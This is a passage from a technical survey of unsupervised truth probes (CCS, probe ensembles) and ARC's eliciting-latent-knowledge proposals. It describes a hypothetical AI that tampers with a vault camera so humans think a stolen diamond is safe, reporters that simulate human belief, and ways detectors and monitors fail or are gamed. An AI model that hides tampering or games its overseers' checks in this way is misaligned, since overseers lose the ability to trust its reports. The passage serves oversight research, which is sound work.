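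The probes were also less consistent than the loss is meant to make them. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. They often classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, and could still answer correctly. For example, if the right answer is "yes" and a probe gives the two texts 0.95 and 0.90, the loss is 1.53, but the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.90 is 0.525, just enough for a "yes".

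### Burns's argument from few truth-like features

Burns accepted that a model might represent several truth-like features, such as "is true" and "is what a human would say". But he expected there to be only a few of them, so that researchers could list them all and use a little extra information to pick the right one. This amounts to diversifying and then disambiguating, with the hope of doing both without labels. The argument has four premises:

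- A model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
- A search similar to CCS can find all of them.
- One of them corresponds to what the model represents as actually true.
- A few bits of information are enough to identify that one.

Three bits are enough to pick out one of eight candidates, because three yes-or-no answers have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Burns expected to need between one and three bits and thought that even ten, which can distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable. A label provides a full bit only if the remaining candidates are split evenly between "yes" and "no" on that question. If each question separates just one candidate from the others, choosing among eight may take seven labels.

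**How many truth-like features there are.** Burns argued that a model has little reason to compute what Bill Gates would think of a statement unless the prompt asks about him. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, an early response, doubted that a model would have only a few truth-like features, because many systems of belief are truth-like. Farquhar and colleagues similarly objected that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

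The experiments with Alice show that a prompt can make a character's opinion prominent, but Burns had allowed for that. Neither those experiments nor Roger's counted the distinct truth-like features a model represents under ordinary prompts. The exact number may also matter less than either side suggests, since someone with a complete list of a million candidates and well-chosen questions would need only 20 bits of information to identify the right one.

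The premise that a search can list the candidates has weaker support. Roger's search returned 20 directions without reaching a clear end, and many of them may have been duplicates. Burns suggested looking for features whose answers are uncorrelated with those already found, which should produce fewer duplicates but could miss the rival that matters. If "is true" and "is widely believed" agree on 95% of a balanced set of questions, the correlation between their answers is 0.9. A search for uncorrelated answers would reject one after finding the other, just as DivDis penalises two rules that agree too often. The theorem also shows that the loss cannot distinguish a real candidate from an arbitrary pattern, so any limit on the list's length must come from the model and the probe.

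CCS can miss information that is present in a model's activations. On the topic classification task, all the unsupervised methods were close to chance with one of the 11-billion-parameter models, although logistic regression could solve the task from the same activations.

This premise is even harder to check for questions that people cannot answer. Burns thought that current models might represent only roughly what humans would call true, and that more capable models would also represent what is actually true. The results on ordinary datasets provide little evidence about this, because people know the answers to those questions.

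To distinguish what the model represents as true from what a human would say, Burns suggested using questions that are too hard for people. The feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 0.5 on these questions, while the feature for what the model represents as true should give probabilities near 0 or 1. But people are often confident and wrong. A model might also represent the beliefs of a character who is both knowledgeable and mistaken, and the feature for those beliefs would look just as confident.

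The CCS loss makes this test harder to use because it penalises a probe for being undecided. A probe that gives both texts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so training encourages a probe that tracks human opinion to answer any hard questions in the training set confidently. To preserve the signal, a researcher would have to keep those questions out of training and hope that the probe was uncertain when tested on them.

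Labels would be a more direct way to choose, but someone would need to find questions on which the candidates disagree and know the answers. This was easy in Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment because they had designed the disagreement. If the rival is unknown, finding such questions could take much more work than labelling three of them.

In a later discussion of their paper, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and about 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. Both figures are judgements they collected in a poll among themselves.

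### Variants that change or check the direction

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes cluster normalisation to keep CCS from learning the wrong prominent feature. Ordinary normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, but the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect knowledge. Cluster normalisation therefore groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately.

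The table for "banana" and "shed" shows why this can help. The "Yes" texts average zero overall, so ordinary normalisation leaves the pattern in place. Within the "banana" group, however, the "Yes" texts average +1 and the "No" texts average −1. Subtracting these averages turns every entry in the group into zero, and doing the same for the "shed" group removes the rest of the pattern. The information about truth remains if both groups include questions with each answer.

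Cluster normalisation would be less useful against the Alice who opposes capitalism. For texts about companies, her answers are always the opposite of the correct ones, so both sets of answers depend on the same differences between texts. After removing the average for this group, a probe could still give either the correct answers or hers. The method also depends on whether the groups happen to match the misleading feature.

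Another approach is to add logical requirements. Hänni, writing for a team of six researchers, proposed searching for features that satisfy other rules of inference as well as negation. One rule is that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q must be true. In terms of the scores t that a probe gives to statements, this could become

min(t(P), t(P implies Q), 1 − t(Q)) = 0,

and training could penalise any departure from zero. The team had not tested these extensions when Hänni described them.

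Requiring answers to follow the rules of logic would remove many arbitrary patterns. For the statements P, Q and "P and Q", requiring only that each statement and its negation get opposite answers leaves eight possible sets of answers. The meaning of "and" reduces these to four, because the answers for P and Q determine the third. But a simulated character's beliefs can be false and still follow the rules of logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem for any method that adds consistency requirements.

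CCS also has a more basic reliability problem. EleutherAI, a research group that developed a successor to CCS, reports that results can vary greatly between runs, datasets and models, and that finding a good probe may take many attempts. Without labels, a researcher may not know which attempt produced a good probe.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) used CCS to compare 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They trained ordinary CCS probes on pairs of safe and harmful statements, then measured whether the answers were coherent across each pair. They say they aimed to evaluate the probes rather than improve them, so their work does not change how CCS chooses a direction.

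One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

CI = p(x⁺) p(y⁺) + p(x⁻) p(y⁻),

where x is the safe statement, y is the harmful one, and the signs show whether "Yes" or "No" follows. If a probe gives the two "Yes" texts 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" texts 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If it accepts both statements, with 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes" and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the index is 0.77, which indicates a contradiction.

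This measure can expose some misleading probes. If the same irrelevant word follows both statements, a probe that tracks the word might assign 0.95 to both "Yes" texts and 0.05 to both "No" texts. The CCS loss would be only 0.0025, but the contradiction index would be 0.905.

The contradiction index is less useful for identifying the concept behind a coherent set of answers. One of Sadiekh and colleagues' pairs contrasts the claim that women are effective leaders in many fields with the claim that they are too emotional to lead. A probe for truth and a probe for social acceptability would both accept the first claim and reject the second, so they would score equally well on the index. Telling them apart would require statements that are true but offensive, or false but polite.

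## Ensembles of truth probes tested against misleading features

A search without labels can return many directions, and a researcher may have no reliable way to tell which one represents truth. The researcher could instead combine them all and hope that truth outweighs everything else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and a range of existing methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The team included Fabien Roger, who had earlier found the 20 perpendicular CCS directions.

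Canavan and colleagues consider two approaches to tasks that are too hard for people to label. Unsupervised elicitation uses only unlabelled examples of the hard task. Easy-to-hard generalisation uses only labelled examples of a much easier task and relies on the result carrying over to the hard one. Both had done well in earlier tests. For example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their unsupervised algorithm was competitive with training on human labels for maths problems, common misconceptions and judgements of helpfulness. But Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look more reliable than they would be in practice.

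### Three ways in which real data are harder

In the usual datasets, truth tends to be the feature that stands out most in the model's activations. True and false examples are about equally common, and the model could know the answer to every question.

A real task may lack all of these advantages. Political leaning or popular belief may stand out more than truth. If someone wants to detect malicious code, nearly all the available examples will be harmless. Some research questions are too vague or too hard for the model, so the right output is uncertainty rather than a confident "yes" or "no". Canavan and colleagues built or adapted datasets for each problem and tested them on two sizes of Llama 3.1:

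| Dataset | Question | Difficulty | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with added features | Which of two solutions to a maths problem is correct? | A professor's opinion, unusual punctuation or a change of tense | 8 billion |
| LIAR | Is a political statement factually correct? | Political leaning | 8 billion |
| Civil Comments | Is an online comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | 8 billion |
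| GSM8K, unbalanced | Is a solution correct? | Between 0% and 100% of training solutions are correct | 8 billion |
| Ctrl-Z | Is a sequence of ten computer commands malicious? | 50%, 99% or 100% of training sequences are safe | 8 and 70 billion |
| GSM8K with political opinions | Is a claim correct? | The opinions have no correct answer | 70 billion |

### How the ensembles work

As in CCS, each question becomes a pair of texts that differ only in the answer, and the researcher normalises the activations for the two answers separately. A probe w then gives the question the score

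w · (a⁺ − a⁻),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the normalised activations for the two texts. Canavan and colleagues used ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, which they obtained in two ways.

Random probes are untrained directions drawn at random. Principal components come from PCA on the differences a⁺ − a⁻. Each component after the first captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones.

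The ensemble's score is a weighted sum of its members' scores. Under consensus weighting, the members join one at a time. Each new probe labels the training set and receives a weight of +1 if its labels match the current ensemble's on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The negative weight reverses a probe that points the opposite way, so that it doesn't cancel the others.

Easy-to-hard weighting, the second rule, uses labels from an easy task. Canavan and colleagues took a dataset of statements that one number is larger than another and measured each probe's AUROC on it. If A_k is the AUROC of probe k, its weight is

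exp[(A_k − 0.5)/0.1] / Σ_i exp[(A_i − 0.5)/0.1].

For three probes with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are 94%, 5% and 2%. A good probe gets a smaller share of the weight in a larger ensemble. If one of 128 probes has an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest are at 0.5, the good one receives 30% of the weight. The formula resembles HyRe's, but HyRe uses labels from the target task.

Neither kind of ensemble trains its members to disagree. Random probes differ by chance. The scores of different principal components are uncorrelated on the training examples, which is close to the independence that DivDis aims for. But the components don't have to fit any labels, so most of them are not rival hypotheses in the sense used so far.

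The tests also relied on some labels. For the purely unsupervised methods, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end of the scale gave the higher AUROC to mean "true". They also used the layer at which CCS worked best on unmodified GSM8K. Someone working on a task that people cannot label could not make either choice this way.

The ensembles were compared with single probes, including CCS, the first principal component and a probe trained on the number comparisons. Another comparison was a hybrid that trains one probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples plus a supervised loss for the easy ones. Other methods only prompt the model. In bootstrapped prompting, for example, the model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompts for the next round of labelling.

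### A professor's opinion

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. For each problem, the prompt contains one correct and one incorrect solution, and a statement that the first is more correct than the second. The sycophancy version adds that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. "Is correct" and "agrees with the professor" therefore differ on half the questions. This is a mix rate of 0.5, which suits DivDis, but Canavan and colleagues did not include a method that trains for disagreement.

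Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and within 2 points when one solution was in the past or future tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

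A loss of 10 points can mean that a method follows the professor quite often. Suppose a method is 80% accurate on unmodified problems and switches to the professor's answer on a fraction f of the modified ones. The professor is right half the time, so the method's accuracy becomes

0.8(1 − f) + 0.5f.

A fall to 70% corresponds to f = 1/3.

Part of the accuracy loss could be reasonable, however. The prompt contains no sign that the professor's answer is random, and anyone unsure of the solution would normally give some weight to a professor's opinion. The opinion may therefore change what the model represents as true, and then even a perfect truth probe would lose accuracy.

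Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of the professor's opinion. Cluster normalisation, the variant of CCS that normalises similar pairs in groups, did not noticeably improve CCS or the first principal component. They also rescaled the ensemble members to give their scores equal variance, so that those that varied most would not dominate the sum, but this made the ensembles worse. In an ensemble of principal components, rescaling gives the 128th component as much influence as the first, so it may have added mostly noise.

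### Political leaning and toxicity

The features in LIAR and Civil Comments were already in the data. LIAR contains political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, with labels for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a probe that tracked leaning perfectly would do no better than chance on correctness. Only the prompt indicates whether to judge correctness or leaning.

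When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched leaning better. This is the clearest success for ensembles in the study, but a method's answers can match correctness better than leaning without being very accurate.

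The success did not carry over to Civil Comments. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, the ensembles of principal components matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The same was true of every other unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting. Bootstrapped prompting had failed on LIAR, so a researcher who compared it with the ensembles only on that dataset would have chosen the wrong method for Civil Comments.

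Canavan and colleagues do not explain why the ensembles of principal components did better on LIAR. Political leaning might be concentrated in a few components there, so the others could outweigh it, while toxicity might be spread over more of them. They would have to examine the individual components to check this.

### Why combining probes can make things worse

The reason to use an ensemble is that one of its probes may correspond to truth even if the most salient one does not. But in 4,096 dimensions, even the closest of 256 random probes would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the truth direction, so a random ensemble has to combine many poor probes to produce a truth direction. The first 128 principal components have a different weakness, because they leave out any feature that varies too little, which could include truth.

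Even when truth is present, consensus weighting can favour whatever is most salient. Suppose each probe gives a claim the score

3as + bt,

where s is +1 if the professor supports the claim and −1 if not, and t is +1 if the claim is correct and −1 if not. Each probe has its own values of a and b, which are +1 or −1 at random. The factor of 3 makes the professor's opinion more salient than correctness.

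Since 3 is larger than 1, the sign of the score depends only on a and s, so two probes agree exactly when they have the same a. The consensus rule therefore reverses every probe whose a differs from the first one's. In an ensemble of 128 probes, the professor's opinion then contributes 3 × 128 = 384 to the total score. The values of b are still random relative to each other and mostly cancel, so correctness contributes around √128, or about 11.

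| Number of probes | Contribution of the professor's opinion | Typical contribution of correctness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 128 | 384 | 11.3 | 34 |
| 256 | 768 | 16 | 48 |

Adding probes makes this ensemble follow the professor more closely. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, as it did for HyRe, but the probes in this ensemble all share the same error.

Principal components avoid this problem because their scores are uncorrelated, but this also leaves little information for consensus weighting. Two uncorrelated probes typically agree on about half of the examples, so small chance variations in the data can determine whether a component gets +1 or −1.

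More elaborate ways of combining predictors without labels can also fail when the predictors share errors. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each member's reliability from how often the members agree. It assumes that their errors are independent given the correct answer. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a newer label-free method for combining models that check other models' answers, and reports better results than the Dawid–Skene method. But if nearly every member follows the professor, no analysis of their answers alone can show that the professor is wrong.

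Easy-to-hard weighting has a better chance of excluding probes that track agreement with the professor, because the statements about numbers do not mention a professor. A probe that tracks only this agreement should have an AUROC near 0.5 on those statements and receive little weight. The weighting would be less useful against probes that track popular belief, since hardly anyone is mistaken about which of two numbers is larger.

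To work on the hard task, the rule also needs a direction that works for number comparisons. Azizian (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that truth directions differ between tasks and that mixtures of probes did not overcome this, probably because the activations form a separate cluster for each task. Canavan and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adding more of Marks and Tegmark's easy datasets did not help much.

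Information about truth may also be spread over many probes. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on the easy task receives only 1.65 times the weight of a useless one. If twenty of 128 probes each carry a little of this information and the rest carry none, the twenty together get about 23% of the weight.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

The normalisation step in CCS could fail on unbalanced data. If every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true. Normalisation should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

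On GSM8K, CCS and the first principal component did much worse than on balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but at least as well when all of them were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising. Incorrect solutions may vary more in how wrong they look, which would still give a probe something to learn from.

The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, which contains sequences of commands that an AI system ran. In the malicious sequences, the system downloads and runs harmless stand-in malware while appearing to do an ordinary task. Unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced training data, and Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length.

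When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the single probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe doesn't use the training sequences, so their balance cannot affect it. The ensembles with easy-to-hard weights did no better than 0.75, even though they had the same easy labels. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the single probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

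Ctrl-Z also contains an unintended clue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could do better than chance by detecting that model's style.

To test whether methods recognise questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. Let G be the scores on maths, P the scores on opinions, and μ_G and μ_P their averages. The relative confidence on maths is

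½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

If the averages are equal and the variances are 4 for maths and 1 for opinions, the relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If both variances are 4, it is 50%. The last term penalises a method that merely separates maths from politics, so if the variances are 4 and 1 but the averages differ by 4, the relative confidence falls to 2/6.5, or 31%.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. CCS mostly learned to separate the two datasets. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but classified all the liberal opinions as correct. The ensemble of principal components with easy-to-hard weights was less accurate on the maths problems. An ensemble could signal uncertainty when its members disagree and their scores cancel, but this didn't happen reliably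 enough.

### Failures that would go unnoticed

Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method was reliable on any of the three challenges and that ensembles only partly reduce the damage. They acknowledge that they did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results do not directly contradict those of Wen and colleagues. They replaced Wen and colleagues' algorithm with bootstrapped prompting because it needs much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also acknowledge that the mixture of maths and politics is unrealistic and that they did not consider AI systems that deliberately interfere with the probes.

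A researcher might be able to partly repair an unbalanced training set, for example by using the model's own rough answers to select a more balanced sample. But those answers could follow a misleading feature, and the new sample would then be balanced on that feature instead of truth.

Canavan and colleagues mainly warn that these failures could remain hidden. People would most want an unsupervised method for tasks they can't check, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways no human would notice. Good results on GSM8K would not show that the method works on those tasks, and without labels for the real task, its failure might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Agreement within an ensemble would not reveal the failure, since probes that all follow the same misleading feature also agree. They therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets with the problems expected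 in actual use.

### Other ways to build an ensemble and choose from it

Other recent work on probe ensembles mostly uses labels. *Telling FIBS* trains six linear probes to detect sabotage, each at a different layer between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. Each probe fits the same labels independently, so the differences between probes come from the layers. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) report that combining layers raised AUROC by 29% on one deception test and by 78% on another. If these are relative gains, the single-layer probe in the second test had an AUROC of at most 0.56, since AUROC cannot exceed 1. They also found that the direction for deception rotates gradually from layer to layer, which may be why no single layer was reliable.

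*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* varies the training data instead. It describes ten toxicity probes, each trained on a different set of 500 comments. Their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, which the paper presents as evidence that the probes learned substantially different rules. But Ying and colleagues found that the angle between two probes poorly predicts whether they behave alike, so the ten could still give similar answers.

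A set of probes that includes the right one is also less useful if nobody can identify it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes for deception and found that the best attempt at a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but that choice used the test results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows which type of deception to expect can get part of this gain without using the test results.

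Inspection is another way to choose. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* took the principal components of activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that probes restricted to a small subset of them did nearly as well on three unfamiliar deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. A language model could find some of the useful components by judging the examples that activated each one most and least. DivDis has a similar option, in which a person inspects each head. To separate truth from popular belief this way, the judge would need to see examples where the two differ and know which claims were true.

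## Reporter ensembles in proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

The experimenters in the earlier cases had correct labels, even when their methods didn't use them, so they could check which predictor was right. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a problem in which nobody has correct labels for the cases that matter, because the evidence would fool anyone who tried to label them.

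### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a predictor, which takes in recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in its place while a thief removes it, and the predicted footage would look perfect.

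The predictor must represent the screen or the theft somewhere to predict the footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues add a second head, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

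At least two reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and puts them into human terms. A human simulator extracts only the footage and the actions from that state, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
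|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily hangs a photograph in front of the camera | A photograph of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen between two frames | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters agree on every scene that people can label, so they have the same training loss. Their answers are completely correlated on these scenes, as truth and popular belief are on familiar statements. But if a labeller is fooled, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and fits the data better than the direct translator does.

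Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who thinks of only three others finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, and a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, still fits every label. It gives wrong answers only when the tampering relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors.

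Training could favour the human simulator even with perfect labels. If the predictor represents the world atom by atom, a direct translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. A human simulator only needs a model of how people reason, and that model does not have to grow when the predictor does. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler and faster than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues therefore doubt that a general preference for simple or fast reporters would always solve the problem.

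### Letting any reporter reject a plan

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to manage a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. To make the reporters differ, they would vary the penalties on complexity and computation, the network designs, the optimisation methods and the people who supply the labels.

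This gives each reporter a veto instead of a vote, and it relies on an asymmetry in the reporters' likely errors. A reporter that performs well in training and badly afterwards has most likely learned something like human simulation, so it typically errs by calling an unsafe plan safe because people would think it safe. If one reporter raises an alarm that no person would have raised, the alarm probably comes from something in the predictor's state, so it deserves attention even if nineteen other reporters disagree.

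The veto also explains a remark in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) that even a single direct translator in the ensemble would capture most of the value. One translator alongside nineteen simulators would not change the result of a majority vote, but with a veto it blocks every plan that the predictor represents as tampering, even if nobody knows which reporter is the translator.

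The difficulty is getting that one translator. Suppose twenty reporters are each trained in a different way, and each has an independent 10% chance of being a direct translator. The probability that at least one is a direct translator is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the chances may not be independent. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation for a particular predictor, all twenty training methods might produce human simulators, just as all 100 BERT models failed on passive sentences.

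A veto replaces the disambiguate step but produces more false alarms. If twenty reporters each wrongly report tampering on 1% of harmless plans, and their mistakes are independent, the ensemble rejects about 18% of harmless plans. That might be acceptable in the vault, where the system can search for another plan. The method is less useful when neither answer is a safe default. For example, rejecting every statement that any probe classifies as false would not separate truth from popular belief, because a probe for popular belief would veto true statements that most people deny.

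### Choosing the translator without labels

Keeping only the best reporter would be harder. In DivDis, a person labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and these labels determine which head to keep. But a direct translator and a human simulator disagree exactly when a person would give the wrong answer, so the person's labels would select the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues mention a partial test, which is to train reporters on labels from less capable judges and evaluate them against unseen labels from more capable judges. This could expose a reporter that simulates the weaker judges, but not one that simulates the stronger judges or the best judges people could ever provide.

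In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Some entrants proposed training several reporters on different data or from different random seeds, then selecting reporters by their agreement with the rest instead of by labels. ARC objects that this can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators. If training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them too.

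For example, suppose nine of ten reporters have learned to simulate the same kind of person and the tenth is a direct translator. When somebody tampers with the camera undetectably, each simulator agrees with eight of the other nine reporters, and the translator agrees with none. Selecting for agreement therefore removes the translator, but it would remove the simulator if there were nine translators and one simulator. It reinforces whichever kind of reporter training already tends to produce.

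A researcher could instead keep the outlier, assuming that translators are rare. But a reporter that had learned an arbitrary rule would also be an outlier, and the researcher couldn't tell it from a translator by its isolation alone. The veto would let both reporters block plans, even though the arbitrary rule would provide no good reason to block them.

### Giving each reporter a random part of the predictor

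Another group of entrants tried to change which rules the reporters could learn. Each reporter would receive only a random subset of the predictor's activations. Some subsets might contain what a direct translator needs but not what a human simulator needs. A reporter given one of these subsets would have to translate to fit the training labels.

Suppose translation requires 20 particular activations, simulation requires three others, and each activation has a one-half chance of being in a given reporter's subset. The chance that the subset contains all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, while the chance that it contains all three is one in eight. Among 1,000 reporters, about 125 could simulate, and the chance that at least one could translate is about 0.1%.

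However, these numbers make the proposal look worse than it is, because the researcher can keep more activations. If each one has a 90% chance of inclusion, 12.2% of subsets permit translation. The question is then how many of those also permit simulation, and this depends on where the predictor stores the information:

| Activations that permit simulation | Subsets that permit translation | Subsets that permit translation but not simulation |
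|---|---|---|
| Three, separate from the 20 needed for translation | 12.2% | 3.3% |
| Three of the same 20 | 12.2% | None |
| Any of 40 separate groups of three | 12.2% | Practically none |

The first row is encouraging, since an ensemble of 100 reporters would include about three that can translate but cannot simulate. In the second row, every subset that allows translation also allows simulation. In the third, the information for simulation is in so many places that random removal almost never eliminates it. This third case seems quite possible for footage, which may affect many activations at once.

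The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses this possibility as its counterexample. If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, nearly every subset that permits translation may also permit simulation. Needing fewer activations makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, as the first row shows. ARC adds that cleverer ways of choosing which activations to remove might work better but would face the same kind of counterexample.

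Even in the favourable case, the researcher could not identify the useful reporters from training loss. About 73% of the subsets in the first row allow simulation, so only about 4% of the reporters that can fit the labels are unable to simulate. The researcher could train another model to reconstruct the footage from each subset and discard the subsets for which it succeeds. Several entrants suggested a penalty of this kind.

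But a reporter may not need the footage to predict what people will believe. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and later steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the thief has altered the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will steal it. A reporter with access only to this part of the predictor's computation would have enough information to give the human answer but not the true one.

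### Rewarding reporters for different answers

None of the main groups of contest proposals that ARC described trains reporters to disagree with one another, the way DivDis and ACE train their heads to. The closest idea, which some entrants suggested, is to reward a single reporter for giving answers that vary more with the predictor's state. This is meant to favor a direct translator over a human simulator. For example, two predictions might have identical footage, but in one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A direct translator gives different answers in the two cases, while a human simulator gives the same ones.

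The Alignment Research Center found a simple way to exploit this reward. A reporter could work out which explanations a person would consider possible, then choose among them using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If people thought there was a 1% chance of hidden tampering, the reporter would report tampering in an arbitrary 1% of such cases. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without reflecting what the state represents.

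Two reporters could satisfy a disagreement term in the same way, by giving the labelled answers on scenes that people understand and different answers on the others. But ACE's results on tampered measurements, a testable special case of this problem, showed that training does not always produce such arbitrary disagreement.

Training reporters to disagree also conflicts with letting any one of them veto a plan. Christiano and colleagues warn that their argument for listening to any alarm fails if training rewards a reporter for being alarming or for being "diverse for diversity's sake". Suppose 1% of plans involve hidden tampering and a direct translator in the ensemble detects all of them. If the ensemble also raises false alarms on 1% of harmless plans, about half of its alarms are real. If disagreement training makes it raise false alarms on half of the harmless plans, only about 2% of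 its alarms are real, and the veto blocks about half of all plans.

Reporters that differ only by chance may all learn to simulate people. Training them to differ may produce a translator among them, but their alarms are then no longer good evidence of tampering. ACE's one-directional loss for tampered measurements is a compromise, but it still requires an estimate of how common tampering is, and nobody would have examples of undetectable tampering by a powerful system to base one on.

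### A reporter for each of several predictors

Some winning entries proposed training a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter R_k for each M_k. For a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later reporter would start from the previous one, and training would penalise the size of the change rather than the complexity of the whole reporter.

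Suppose a new human simulator requires 100 units of complexity, and adapting a direct translator to the next predictor requires five. After 30 steps, the translator has accumulated 150 units and may be more complex than a human simulator. But at each step, adapting the translator requires only five more units, while switching to a human simulator requires about 100, so training keeps the translator.

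The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world. At first, it could average predictions from the new and old representations, giving the new ones very little weight. The predictor's output would then change gradually, but the reporter would need a complete translator for the new representation. If that translator requires 200 units and a human simulator requires 100, training will add the simulator. The reporter could then become a hybrid that translates when the predictor uses the old representation and simulates when it uses the new one.

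Each of these reporters is paired with a different predictor, and only the last one answers questions about the final system, so they are not an ensemble of rival hypotheses. The method is meant to preserve one good reporter instead of producing several and choosing among them. It might be combined with an ensemble by running several such series, but if the same new representation appears in all of them, they could all fail at that point.

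ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It gave prizes to proposals that overcame the counterexamples it had already listed, so a prize did not mean the proposal solved the problem. ARC lists the rule that reporters must agree under "other proposals", not among the prize-winning strategies.

### Debate between reporters

Agreement and vetoes use only the reporters' answers. In a debate, reporters would also criticise one another's answers, and a person would judge the arguments. One proposal trains several reporters so that one gains reward when another loses it. Each reporter models how causes in a scene lead to effects, and argues about which parts of the predictor's state explain its prediction. The judge can ask what would have happened if some fact had been different.

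The opposing rewards are meant to keep the reporters from becoming identical, so this proposal is the closest of the reporter proposals to explicit diversity training. But the reporters are rewarded for arguing successfully, and two human simulators could argue opposite sides without either learning to translate. The main hope is that a false account of the world will be harder to defend than a true one.

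Christiano and colleagues give an example of an inconsistency that such a debate might expose. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory. The predictor assigns a 49% chance that this corrupts the camera so that the diamond appears safe, and a 1% chance that the plan actually stops the thief. People notice the memory access but do not understand its effect. When they see the diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations.

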